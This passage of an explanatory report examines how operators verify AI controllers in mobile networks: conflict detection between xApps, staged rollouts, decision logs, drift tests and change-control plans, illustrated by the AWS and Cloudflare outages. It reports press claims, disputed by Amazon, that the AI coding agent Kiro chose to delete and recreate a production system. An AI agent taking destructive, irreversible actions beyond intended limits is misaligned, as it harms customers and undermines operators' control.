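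| Implicit | They affect each other through a link the operator can't observe | An rApp switches off a cell, its phones transmit more strongly to reach a distant one, and the extra interference misleads an xApp elsewhere | Look for unexplained patterns in network data |

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says the O-RAN Alliance's definitions make the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. The difference depends mostly on what the operator knows. For example, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) calls a conflict implicit if the observed effect is missing from a catalogue of known links. If an engineer then added the link to the catalogue, the same conflict would count as indirect, although the network had not changed. An operator that reports no implicit conflicts may therefore not have looked for any.

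Counts of conflicts can also mislead. In the test network of *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026), three copies of an xApp each guaranteed one phone 40% of the radio capacity. Each guarantee would fit on its own, but together they add up to 120%. They also broke the upper limits that another xApp was setting for the slices. The detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 implicit ones.

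Each round of orders broke three slice limits and one shared budget, so the three-to-one ratio of direct to indirect conflicts reflects the test design, not how common each type is. The detector also ignored repeats of the same conflict for 20 seconds, so the totals mostly reflect how long the test ran. The researchers had switched off conflict resolution, and the counts don't show whether any user noticed a problem.

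### What a test before deployment can predict

PACIFISTA is a system for predicting conflicts before an operator installs an application in its live network. It works in five steps:

1. The developer lists the settings that the application controls.
2. The operator runs the application in an isolated test network under various conditions, such as different numbers of phones and amounts of traffic, and records its decisions and their effects.
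3. The software looks for settings and measurements that more than one application affects.
4. It compares the recorded behaviour of each pair of applications and calculates how severe their conflict is, from 0 to 1.
5. The operator chooses the highest severity it will tolerate. The software then goes through the conflicting applications in order of priority and leaves out any that would exceed this limit alongside one it has already accepted.

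One way to compare two applications is to find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their decisions. Suppose one application gives a slice 10 blocks of radio capacity or fewer in 90% of its decisions, and another in only 20%. The gap at 10 blocks is 0.7, and if no other gap is larger, the distance between the applications is 0.7. Brach del Prever and colleagues find this measure good for detecting conflicts, but to judge severity they prefer one based on the area between the two curves. Two pairs of their applications (xApps) had almost the same largest gap, 0.98 and 1.00, while the area measure gave 0.49 and 0.81.

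The experiments used a network emulator, with one base station and six phones in a reconstruction of part of Rome. One xApp was designed to maximise data speed and achieved about 4 megabits per second on its own. Another was designed to save energy and gave the same slice only about 5 of the 50 available blocks. When both ran at once, the allocation swung back and forth. Data speed fell to about half of the first xApp's speed alone, yet the slice used more capacity than under the energy saver alone, so neither goal was met.

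Neither of these xApps used AI; each drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds. The experiment therefore shows how much harm contradictory orders can do, but not how often learned controllers would contradict each other. The paper's abstract gives lower figures: losses of up to 30% for applications with conflicting goals and 16% of data speed for some with similar goals. The 30% may refer to a different measure or pair of applications.

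Brach del Prever and colleagues also tested three xApps that had learned by trial and error. Two of them divided capacity among slices, and the largest gap between their allocations was only 0.11. This is encouraging, but all three xApps had the same goals and training method, and products from rival suppliers could differ much more.

Some conflicts over a setting do no harm. Two of the random xApps gave a low-latency slice very different amounts of capacity, but the queue of data waiting for its users hardly changed because the slice needed little capacity. The conflict between saving energy and maximising speed can also disappear at night, when there is little traffic. An operator that banned every pair with a potential conflict would lose useful applications for no benefit.

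The severity score has no unit, which makes the tolerance hard to choose. For the slice that carries ordinary mobile data, one pair of random xApps scored 0.21 and another 0.59. An operator with a tolerance of 0.4 would accept the first pair and reject the second, but couldn't tell from either score how many megabits its customers would lose. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) criticises PACIFISTA for this. Without a prediction of how the network will perform, the operator has nothing to compare with its actual performance later.

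Comparing separate recordings also misses timing. Suppose two applications each give a slice 10 blocks half the time and 40 blocks the other half. Their distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0, even if the applications always conflict because one chooses 40 whenever the other chooses 10. Running them together would reveal this, and PACIFISTA can profile a group of applications as if it were one. But the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty applications form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the operator would have to test each group under every condition of interest.

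Later systems try to learn such relationships from data. According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), one called GRAPHICA predicts all three kinds of conflict and identifies the xApp that causes each. This could save engineers time, but it doesn't determine whether the operator can tolerate the result.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation without AI can fail in the same way. On 19 October 2025, an unlucky interaction between programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, took down many online services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how it happened.

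DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that updates continue if one of them fails. Two of them, here called A and B, interfered with each other in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

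1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and B quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. A then replaced B's plan for DynamoDB's main address with its own old one. Its check was out of date by this time, and it didn't check again.
4. B's clean-up routine deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one that A had just put into use.

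DynamoDB's main address record was now empty. The Enactors couldn't repair it because the active plan no longer existed, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They found the source of the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours.

The trouble then spread to systems that had no such defect. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a time-limited claim on each one. Many claims had expired during the outage, and the software tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to slow incoming work and restart machines. Later, delays in sending network settings to new virtual machines caused automatic health checks to fail on healthy machines. The checks repeatedly removed these machines from service and restored them when a later check passed. Engineers eventually switched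 off part of this automation too. The whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

A test of a single Enactor would probably have found nothing wrong, since checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans are both reasonable. Making the check part of the write, so that a plan takes effect only if it is still the newest at that instant, could have prevented the outage. A rule against deleting a plan in use would also have worked, and it is more robust because it protects the record whatever sequence of events leads to the deletion.

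AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose when failed health checks trigger an automatic switch-over. Mobile operators could similarly limit how many neighbouring cells all controllers together may switch off in an hour.

This account comes from AWS, whose own system failed. AWS has committed to publishing such a summary after every major failure and keeping it available for at least five years. This one is detailed and not very flattering, but AWS decided what went into it. AWS also had all the logs, whereas investigators in the edge-node case would need logs from two companies to find out whether the mobile operator's order, the cloud company's order or only their timing was to blame.

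### Decisions that carry their assumptions

Enactor A's check was correct when A made it and wrong when A relied on it. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, propose a general remedy for this problem. Each decision *d* would have three parts:

*d* = (*a*, *α*, *δ*)

Here *a* is the action, *α* is the set of assumptions that make it acceptable, and *δ* is the set of resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision is valid at a given time only if the network's state satisfies *α* and the dependencies have stayed within acceptable limits. Software between the controllers and the network monitors both conditions and rechecks the decision when something relevant changes.

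Belter and Głąbowski illustrate this with an energy controller that proposes to switch off part of a cell's radio capacity. Suppose the cell uses two frequency bands, X and Y, and each can carry 100 megabits per second. The controller proposes to switch off X, assuming that demand will stay below 90 megabits per second, that Y is working, and that no other controller needs X.

| Time | Event | Do the assumptions hold? | Response |
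|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | Demand is 60, and the energy controller schedules the switch-off for 23:02 | Yes | The layer accepts the order |
| 23:01 | A capacity controller predicts a demand of 140 after a concert | No, because Y can't carry 140 alone | The layer withdraws its approval |
| 23:02 | The switch-off is due | No | X stays on at reduced power |

The layer changes the energy controller's order because, in this example, the operator ranks capacity above energy saving. It could also delay the order until the crowd has gone home, or reject it. If the prediction arrived at 23:05, when X was already off, the layer could switch X back on.

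Finding out what a decision assumes is harder. A neural network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski would assemble one from the operator's rules, the network's state at the time of the decision, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and experience with similar decisions. If little is known, the layer might treat a decision as valid only while the conditions observed at the time remain unchanged. But traffic changes every second, so almost every decision would soon become invalid unless somebody specified how much change is acceptable.

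The emergency cell would still be at risk. If a neighbouring mast closed, the layer would recheck the decision only if the operator had stated that the decision depends on another cell covering the valley.

Rechecking also takes time, and the controller's decision, the check and the execution must fit into one control cycle. If an xApp has 100 milliseconds and needs 60 to decide and 25 to act, 15 remain for the check. Vijay and Ethiraj's rule check for 5G networks took 142 milliseconds on average. There can also be many interactions to check, since 50 control loops form 1,225 pairs. Belter and Głąbowski propose reducing the work by examining only loops that share a resource and doing slower analysis in the background.

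If time runs out, the layer would reject the lower-priority order and let the other proceed. This makes sense when energy saving conflicts with capacity, but the higher-priority order might be the harmful one. Belter and Głąbowski leave open what should happen when both orders have the same priority.

The proposal describes a concept and an invented case, and the layer has not been built. Nobody yet knows how many harmful decisions it would stop, how many harmless ones it would delay, or whether it could keep pace with a real network. It might not have prevented the AWS outage either, because a plan can still go out of date in the instant between the recheck and the write.

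The layer also has to receive every relevant order. An operator can arrange this in its own network, but its layer would receive the cloud company's order to move work to the edge node only if the cloud company agreed to share it.

### NICT's Verification Collaboration Platform

NICT proposes that companies test their controllers together before relying on them in a shared system. On its Verification Collaboration Platform, they would connect their technologies and test environments, agree on common conditions, and compare the results. NICT lists what each kind of participant could bring, including:

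| Participant | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Mobile operator | Control policies, logs of decisions and failures, tests of its fallback procedures |
| Cloud company | Limits of its computing resources, data on behaviour under combined loads |
| AI developer | The conditions in which its model should work, data on the effects of updates |
| Power company | Data on how supply varies and what constrains it |
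| Business customers | The performance they need |
| Security specialists | Attack scenarios and criteria for judging the response |
| Public institutions | Legal requirements and criteria for verification |

The companies would not have to disclose their models, because the platform compares only results. For the edge node, testers could connect both AIs, simulate a traffic surge and a power shortage at the same time, and see the load reach 110% without knowing how either AI works. This would reveal the problem but might not be enough to solve it, because the companies would still have to decide whose controller should change, and their engineers might need to know why each AI acted as it did.

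NICT plans three phases but gives no dates. In the first, operators introduce AI for a few uses, run it in parallel with rule-based control, and collect comparative data. One possible criterion of success is a measurable difference in control quality in at least three uses. Interested parties also begin discussing the platform's design. In the second phase, several companies compare their systems on the platform and use the results to settle questions of investment and responsibility. In the third, they extend AI control to more areas and give it more autonomy. NICT hopes that trade in test data and interfaces will make participation profitable.

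The platform is still a proposal. Problems like the edge node's are the main reason for having it, but they would not be tested jointly until the second phase. Two companies that already share a node could run their own small test much sooner.

NICT compares the platform with regulatory sandboxes, where an authority lets companies try out new products under its supervision, and with open testing environments such as those of the Telecom Infra Project (TIP), an industry group.

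| | Regulatory sandbox | Open test laboratory | NICT's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual question | How does the law apply to this product, and is it safe enough to offer? | Do these products follow the specification and work together? | How do several organisations' controllers behave together? |
| Who sets the conditions | The authority, usually in a plan agreed with the company | The laboratory or its members | The participants, by agreement |
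| Edge-node overload | Found only if both companies take part | Missed if the test covers only interfaces | Found if the participants agree to test a surge and a power shortage together |

These arrangements differ less from NICT's platform than NICT suggests when it says that, unlike them, the platform is not meant for testing the conformance of a single technology. A regulator could invite a mobile operator and a cloud company into the same sandbox, and an open laboratory could connect their controllers. Extending an existing laboratory might be cheaper than founding a new institution, if its members accept tests of behaviour as well as interfaces.

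### Neutrality, money and liability

NICT calls a platform neutral if it doesn't depend on any single supplier. It objects that on a supplier's own platform, the supplier sets the conditions and controls how results are attributed. The objection is fair, but a group of suppliers can also share an interest. If every participant must agree to a test, the cloud company can veto testing the power shortage and the mobile operator can veto testing the surge. The remaining tests would miss the overload.

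NICT suggests standards bodies, public institutions and consortia of industry, universities and government as possible organisers. A public body could add tests that no supplier wants, and customers could insist on testing the situations they fear most. But public bodies have their own interests. NICT's white paper notes that proposing verification frameworks internationally may influence Japan's position in global rule-making. That doesn't make its proposal wrong, but a foreign company might reasonably want a say in who chooses the tests.

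NICT asks who should pay for verification but names no funder. It expects participants to share the cost and argues that poor coordination already causes them delays and rework. If the largest companies paid most of the cost, the organisers might hesitate to publish results that embarrass those companies. Central funding and unannounced repeat tests, as in the Gujarat pollution audits, might reduce that risk.

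Rivals might take part in joint testing because they could share the cost of a test environment that none of them could build alone, trace failures faster, and bring evidence to standards bodies. But the results can reveal a controller's weaknesses even if its model stays secret. A competitor who learns that a controller fails whenever traffic doubles within a minute can use this in its sales pitch. A market leader with a good reputation has the most to lose from such disclosures and would gain least from taking part, so it would probably join only if large customers or a regulator required joint testing, or if the platform published no more than whether a combination of systems had passed.

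NICT also proposes no rule for who is liable when a jointly verified system fails. It hopes that test results will help companies settle liability in their contracts. Suppose the mobile operator and the cloud company pass a joint test with a moderate surge, and the node later fails in a larger one. The operator can blame the work that the cloud company moved in, the cloud company can blame the surge, and the platform's organisers can say that nobody asked them to test a surge that large. The operator's customers have a contract only with the operator, so it would probably have to compensate them first and then try to recover the money. The AI Act settles part of this problem for sandboxes. Under Article 57, companies remain liable for damage that their sandbox experiments cause to others, but authorities don't fine those that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

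Fixed limits would make responsibility clearer. If the edge node's load is 50% and each company may add at most 20 percentage points, the total can't exceed 90%, whatever either AI decides. The node's owner can enforce the limits automatically. A company that exceeds its limit is responsible. If both stay within their limits and the node still fails, the fault lies with the owner or with whoever calculated the limits. NICT's objection to fixed agreements is weaker here, because a limit on load doesn't depend on how an AI reaches its decisions. But when only one company needs extra capacity, the other's share stays unused.

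## Monitoring, records and re-verification after updates

Tests, proofs and joint trials apply to one version of a controller in one state of the network. Later, suppliers retrain the model, engineers edit the files it reads, and masts close. After each change, the operator has to work out which earlier evidence still holds.

### One update, from shadow operation to rollback

Suppose an operator runs version 7 of an energy-saving rApp on 10,000 small cells, and the supplier delivers version 8, retrained on another year of data. CISA advises operators to test AI sufficiently outside production before deploying it there. Version 8 has passed its laboratory tests, so the operator introduces it in stages. The limits below are invented, and a real operator should set its own before the first stage, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

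| Stage | What version 8 controls | What the operator measures | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation, 30 nights | Nothing; it decides, but version 7 acts | Decisions on which the versions differ, broken rules, time per decision | Any proposal to switch off a listed sole-coverage cell |
| Limited release, 14 nights | 100 cells, some of them in thinly covered areas | Throughput outage, failed connections and energy use, against 100 similar cells under version 7 | Outage more than 0.5 percentage points above the comparison cells, or any coverage gap |
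| Wider release, 4 weeks | 1,000 cells, then 5,000, then all | The same, plus the load on neighbouring cells and on the central software | The same limits, or orders that arrive late |

With one decision per cell per night, shadow operation yields 300,000 decisions. If the versions agree on 98% of them, engineers can concentrate on the other 6,000. Suppose that in 2,000 of these, version 8 would have kept on a cell that version 7 switched off. Those cells were off, so the operator can check whether service suffered. In the other 4,000, which are riskier, version 8 would have switched off a cell that version 7 left on. Because these shadow decisions were not carried out, their consequences are unknown, and engineers can only compare the decisions with the coverage map.

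Version 8 also makes every shadow decision in a network controlled by version 7. If version 8 would have switched off cell A at 23:00 but version 7 left it on, A is still running when version 8 makes its decision about cell B at 23:15. The operator therefore learns little about the combined effect of version 8's decisions over a night.

Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* describes another way to examine an energy-saving agent. Before deployment, engineers calculated which measurements most influenced its decisions, a check that could expose a model that ignores coverage. Once the agent was running in a customer's network, they used a method that summarises an agent's behaviour in plain language to see whether it acted as expected. Ericsson says the work helped win the customer's trust, but doesn't report how often the agent behaved unexpectedly.

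The limited release shows real consequences, but only common ones. If version 8 causes a coverage gap on one cell-night in 1,000, there is about a 25% chance that none will appear in the 1,400 cell-nights of this stage (0.999^1,400). Other faults appear only at larger scale. For example, version 8 might wake every cell at exactly six in the morning, which is harmless with 100 cells but could overload the central software with 10,000. The wider release is therefore still a test, and the operator should leave enough time between its steps for problems to appear.

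If a limit is exceeded, the operator rolls back to version 7 and reactivates the cells that version 8 had switched off. This works only if version 7 can still run. For example, if the update also changed the format of the load measurements, version 7 can't read them. The operator should therefore rehearse the rollback in advance.

The old version of a model is sometimes unsafe too. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a system for governing medical AI, separates the decision about releasing a new model from the alarm about the one in service. Both models can be bad at once, for example when the new one fails its tests and the current one has stopped working well. Rolling back doesn't help then, and a network operator would need its fallback controller.

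### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A staged release only catches faults in the changes that go through it. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a serious outage because of a file that had not gone through a staged release.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that a bot sent each request, and website owners can block requests by score. The model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it should consider. Software regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, so that the model can keep up with new bots. Cloudflare (2025) gives this account of 18 November:

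1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed access permissions in a database. The query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate entries.
2. The file grew past 200 features, the most that the software on Cloudflare's machines could load. The model normally used about 60.
3. The newer version of that software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people.
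4. Engineers stopped the file's distribution at 14:24 and had an earlier, correct version in place by 14:30. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, and it reached the whole network within minutes. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

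A short program that counted the entries and checked for duplicates before publication could have caught the bad file. It would also have helped if the machines had kept using their last valid file whenever a new one was too large. Testing the model would not have helped, because the fault was not in the model.

A staged release of the file might have worked too. If a few machines had loaded each file a minute before the rest, the crash would have shown up there. Engineers would also have had to watch the scores on the older software, because it didn't crash. Staging would slightly slow the response to new bots, which seems acceptable. Cloudflare's list of remedies includes stricter checks on its own configuration files and more ways to switch features off globally, but not a staged release of the file.

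An energy-saving rApp depends on similar files, such as the list of sole-coverage cells. An operator risks the same kind of failure if it tests every model version for weeks but overwrites this list across the network at midnight.

### The AI coding tool at AWS

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked a December 2025 interruption at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate" what it was working on, and a system that customers use was down for 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source as saying the engineers let the agent work "without intervention".

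Amazon rejects this account and blames the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected one service, a tool for analysing AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

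These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything. An agent can choose a destructive repair, and a badly set permission can allow it. Amazon argues that the same problem could arise with any tool or with manual work. That is true of the permission error, but an engineer with the same permission might not have chosen to delete the system.

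If the press account is right, the simplest safeguard would have been a role that could not delete production systems. Requiring a second person to approve any deletion could also have stopped it, if that person read the request properly. Amazon has since introduced a similar check by making peer review mandatory for production access.

AWS published a detailed sequence of events for the DynamoDB outage two months earlier, but Amazon's reply about Kiro contains no timeline. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the claims of unnamed sources against those of a company defending its own product. A record of what the agent proposed, who approved it and which command ran would probably settle the dispute.

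### What a decision record needs

Such a record has to be complete at the time of the decision, because investigators often can't recover the missing parts later. For the emergency cell, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Cell 12: no traffic for 45 minutes, measured at 22:57 |
| Model version | Version 8, with a checksum that identifies the exact file |
| Active policy | Energy-saving policy 31; sole-coverage list dated 3 March |
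| Proposed action | Switch off cell 12 |
| Check result | Passed; cell 12 is not on the sole-coverage list |
| Executed action | Cell 12 switched off |
| Time of decision and of execution | 22:58:04 and 23:00:10 |
| Outcome | Energy use down; neighbouring cells normal; coverage in the valley not measured |

If a neighbouring mast closed in June, an investigator can quickly see that the cause was an out-of-date list. Without the policy field, the record would show only that the order had passed its check. The record needs both times because the network may have changed between them, and it needs separate fields for the proposed and executed actions because a shield may have altered the order.

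The outcome is the easiest field to get wrong. A program that checks only for complaints or slow connections would miss phones without a signal and record the shutdown as a success, when "not measured" would be more accurate.

Operators that keep the old model and its inputs for reruns should keep the training data too, where possible, as Ericsson recommends for investigations after an incident. (The AI Act's logging duty doesn't go into this detail.)

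Storing a slow controller's records costs little. A million decisions a day at 2 kilobytes each come to 2 gigabytes a day, or about 370 gigabytes in six months. Radio scheduling produces far more data. If 10,000 cells each make 1,000 allocations a second and each record takes 200 bytes, complete records would take about 170 terabytes a day. The operator will probably keep only a sample, summary figures, and full records for the seconds before a fault. Investigators then can't reconstruct every allocation, but they rarely need to.

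### When several companies hold the logs

Even when each company keeps good records, those records may not be enough to explain what went wrong. In the earlier example of the overloaded edge node, a mobile operator's AI and a cloud company's AI each added 30% to a load of 50%. The operator's log records its order arriving at 18:00:02, and the cloud company's log records the other order arriving at 18:00:03. If each company's clock could be off by a second, nobody can tell which order came first. The node's owner could solve this by timestamping both orders with a single clock as they arrive.

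The companies may also log the same event under different names, such as "job 5512" and "process 88", with nothing to connect them. They can avoid this by passing one identifier along with the order, from the first decision to the last command, but they have to agree on it before an incident happens.

Outsiders can often see that something failed without seeing why. During Cloudflare's outage, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found within minutes that many services were returning errors. The errors suggested a processing fault on the servers rather than a broken connection. Cloudflare's own review identified the root cause, but a company in a dispute over liability might not publish such a review.

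Combining logs can suggest a false cause. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally failed at about the same time, leading some engineers to think that an attacker was targeting both systems. Lining up the two companies' logs by time would have shown the same misleading pattern.

In the edge-node case, even perfect logs can't show which company was at fault, because neither order alone would have caused the overload. Fault depends on which company should have held back, and the companies have to agree on this in advance.

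### Detecting drift

A controller's test results can go out of date even without an update. To detect this drift, an operator can compare recent inputs with those from the time of testing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, the same measure that PACIFISTA uses to compare applications.

Suppose the operator has 200 load readings from the test period and 200 from this month:

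| Load at or below | Share of readings during testing | Share this month | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 80% | 66% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 92% | 86% | 0.06 |

The largest gap is *D* = 0.20. For samples of *n* and *m* readings, the usual limit is

1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*)),

which is 1.36 × √(400 / 40,000) = 0.136. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap above this limit only about 5% of the time. Since 0.20 is larger, the test reports a shift: the cells are busier than they were.

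The result depends on the number of readings. With 50 in each sample, the limit is 0.27 and the same gap raises no alarm. With 20,000 in each, the limit falls to 0.014, so the test would report a shift of 1.5 percentage points, even though it would hardly affect any decision. As with repeated trials, the readings must also be independent. If all 200 come from one evening, a football match could set off the alarm.

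Operators monitor many measurements, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. With 34 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^34, or about 83%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 34. This raises the limit in the example to about 0.19, and the gap is still just above it.

Afdideh and colleagues tested a drift score of this kind on 34 measurements from hospital patients. They drew 100 batches from the same hospital as the reference data and 100 from a different hospital. With their threshold for minor drift, they had no false alarms, and they detected every batch from the other hospital when batches contained at least 500 patients. They missed some shifts in smaller batches. Two hospitals probably differ more than one mobile network does from month to month, so an operator shouldn't expect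 equally good results.

A detected shift isn't yet evidence of harm. If the cells are busier because a factory has opened nearby, the rApp may simply leave more of them on, as it should. Two scenarios that Afdideh and colleagues constructed for a model that predicts sepsis illustrate the difference:

- Data from a second hospital raised the drift score from 0 to 0.41. On a fixed test set, the retrained model recognised 81% of sepsis cases, up from 75%, but it also raised more false alarms.
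- In the next round the drift score was 0, yet the share of recognised cases fell to 70%, because unsuitable data had got into the training set.

The score covers only changes in the inputs. Afdideh and colleagues leave for later work the case where the same inputs start to mean something different, which is the more dangerous kind of change in a mobile network. When the mast next to the emergency cell closes, the cell's load may stay at zero every night. No test on load will then detect the change, although switching the cell off now has completely different consequences.

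A sensible response to a drift alarm is therefore to check whether throughput outage has risen in the affected cells and to rerun the original tests on recent data. The operator should switch to the fallback controller only if the results are bad or the possible harm is too serious to wait for them. Coverage needs its own monitoring, such as a test phone in the valley.

### When to verify again

The strictest rule is to repeat the full verification after every update, so nobody has to argue about whether a change matters. But if the tests take two weeks, a supplier that retrains its model every month spends nearly half the year in testing, and one that retrains weekly can't keep up. The rule also delays urgent repairs and encourages suppliers to combine many changes into one large update, which is harder to check.

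An operator could instead verify again only if the change exceeds a threshold, for example if more than 1% of decisions on a fixed set of cases differ. Small changes can then add up. After ten updates that each alter 0.9% of decisions, up to 9% may differ from the version that passed, without any update having triggered a test. If the operator also compares each new version with the last fully verified one, and not just with its predecessor, the accumulated difference triggers a test once it exceeds the threshold.

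A threshold on the overall share of decisions that an update changes can miss rare cases. If one decision in 10,000 concerns a cell that provides an area's only coverage, an update could change every one of those decisions and alter only 0.01% of the total. Such cells need a separate threshold, probably zero.

A third option is to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The best-established example comes from US medical devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how it works for devices that use AI. The FDA, the US regulator for medical devices, reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. A plan has three parts:

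- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If an update fails its criteria and the cause is the change itself, the manufacturer has to record the failure and withhold the update. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version, and asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for rolling back updates. Departing from an authorised plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

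The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. An update that reduces them within the agreed limits needs no new application. After another update, the software turns out to predict instability before it begins. Although this is an improvement, the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new application, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions. In another example, the plan covers a change to a program that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer needs a new application because it has to test the change against a different reference standard than the one in the plan.

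*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a real update under such a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps doctors recognise a lung disease on CT scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the first version takes over when these data are missing. The researchers, some of them from the company that makes Fibresolve, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan had allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the first.

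The new version passed easily, recognising 44.6% of patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and correctly clearing 88.0% of those without it, compared with 86.6%. The versions disagreed on only about ten patients, so the study is much stronger evidence that the update did no serious damage than that it helped. A margin of 10 points is also generous. If a manufacturer used it to compare each new version with the previous one, a few updates could remove most of the original performance.

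A plan for the energy-saving rApp could allow monthly retraining on the same kinds of measurements, for the same small cells. In testing, each version would have to keep throughput outage within half a percentage point of the first verified version's and never switch off a cell that provides an area's only coverage. The plan would not cover new inputs or control over large cells.

The AI Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. Under self-assessment, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan, whereas the FDA approves such plans for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that in any jurisdiction, a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when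 applying.

All three options respond to software changes, so none would react to the closure of a mast. The operator needs a separate list of events in its own network that trigger a new check, such as a closed mast, a moved antenna or another company's controller starting work nearby. The check can be small. After a closure, a program could keep all the surrounding cells on while it recalculates their coverage and adds any that have become the only one in their area to the sole-coverage list.

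## What operators and regulators gain and give up with each regime

No single kind of evidence covers every way an AI controller can cause harm, but few operators can afford to collect every kind for every controller. The table compares the options.

| | Institutional audit | Conformity assessment (EU, infrastructure) | Testing before deployment | Formal proof | Runtime check | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
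| What it examines | The operator's duties, procedures and records | The product's design and documents | Behaviour in chosen situations | A model of the controller or the network | Each order | Results in the live network |
| When | Yearly to every few years | Before sale or first use | Before each release | Before a release or a configuration change | Before each order takes effect | All the time |
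| Faults it finds best | Skipped steps, unclear duties | Gaps in risk analysis and planned oversight | Frequent failures | Any breach of the property within the model | Orders that break a written rule | Drift, and harm that someone measures |
| Delay | None | Before the first sale | Before each release | Before each release or change | Milliseconds to minutes per order | None |
| Who pays first | Operator | Supplier | Supplier, operator or both | Supplier or operator | Operator | Operator and supplier |
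| What the checked party discloses | Records and staff time | The technical file, if an authority asks | A working copy of the controller | The neural network's parameters, or just the configuration | The order | Logs and measurements |
| Independence of the checker | Low (own staff) to high (regulator) | None | Low to high, depending on the laboratory | High for the calculation, lower for the choice of property | Depends on who supplies the rules and data | Usually low |
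| After an update | Still covers the organisation | Stands unless the change is substantial | Needs at least a partial repeat | A proof about the old neural network lapses | Keeps working if the rules and data still fit | Needs a new baseline |

The row on costs shows only who pays first. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission pointed out that suppliers eventually pass their costs on to users.

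A runtime check poses little risk to a supplier that wants to keep its model secret, because the check needs access only to the orders the model issues. It does little to help a regulator compare two suppliers, though, because each operator keeps its own record of blocked orders.

### The case for each regime

Product law makes the company that built the controller analyse its risks. If 50 operators buy the same rApp, they don't each have to repeat an analysis that many of them lack the engineers to do well. The supplier also has to finish before the sale, when a redesign is still fairly cheap. Self-assessment avoids a queue at the certification bodies, and fines give suppliers a reason to be careful. Small suppliers may also benefit. The European Commission argued that little-known companies gain most from rules that raise trust in AI generally. The European Parliamentary Research Service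 (2026) cites scholars who take a similar view and describe the AI Act as setting "guardrails, not barriers".

The case for leaving responsibility with the operator, as CISA and NIST do, is that the operator knows local facts, such as that the valley has only one mast, and no supplier could put every such fact into a product. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, plan guidance that accounts for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and that is also meant to help operators tell developers exactly what they need. A purchase specification that reads "never switch off a sole-coverage cell" would have supplied the requirement that was missing in Sharma's case. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute. The EU needed an amending regulation just to move the dates for high-risk systems. An operator that follows no guidance still answers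 to its customers and its sector's regulator when service fails.

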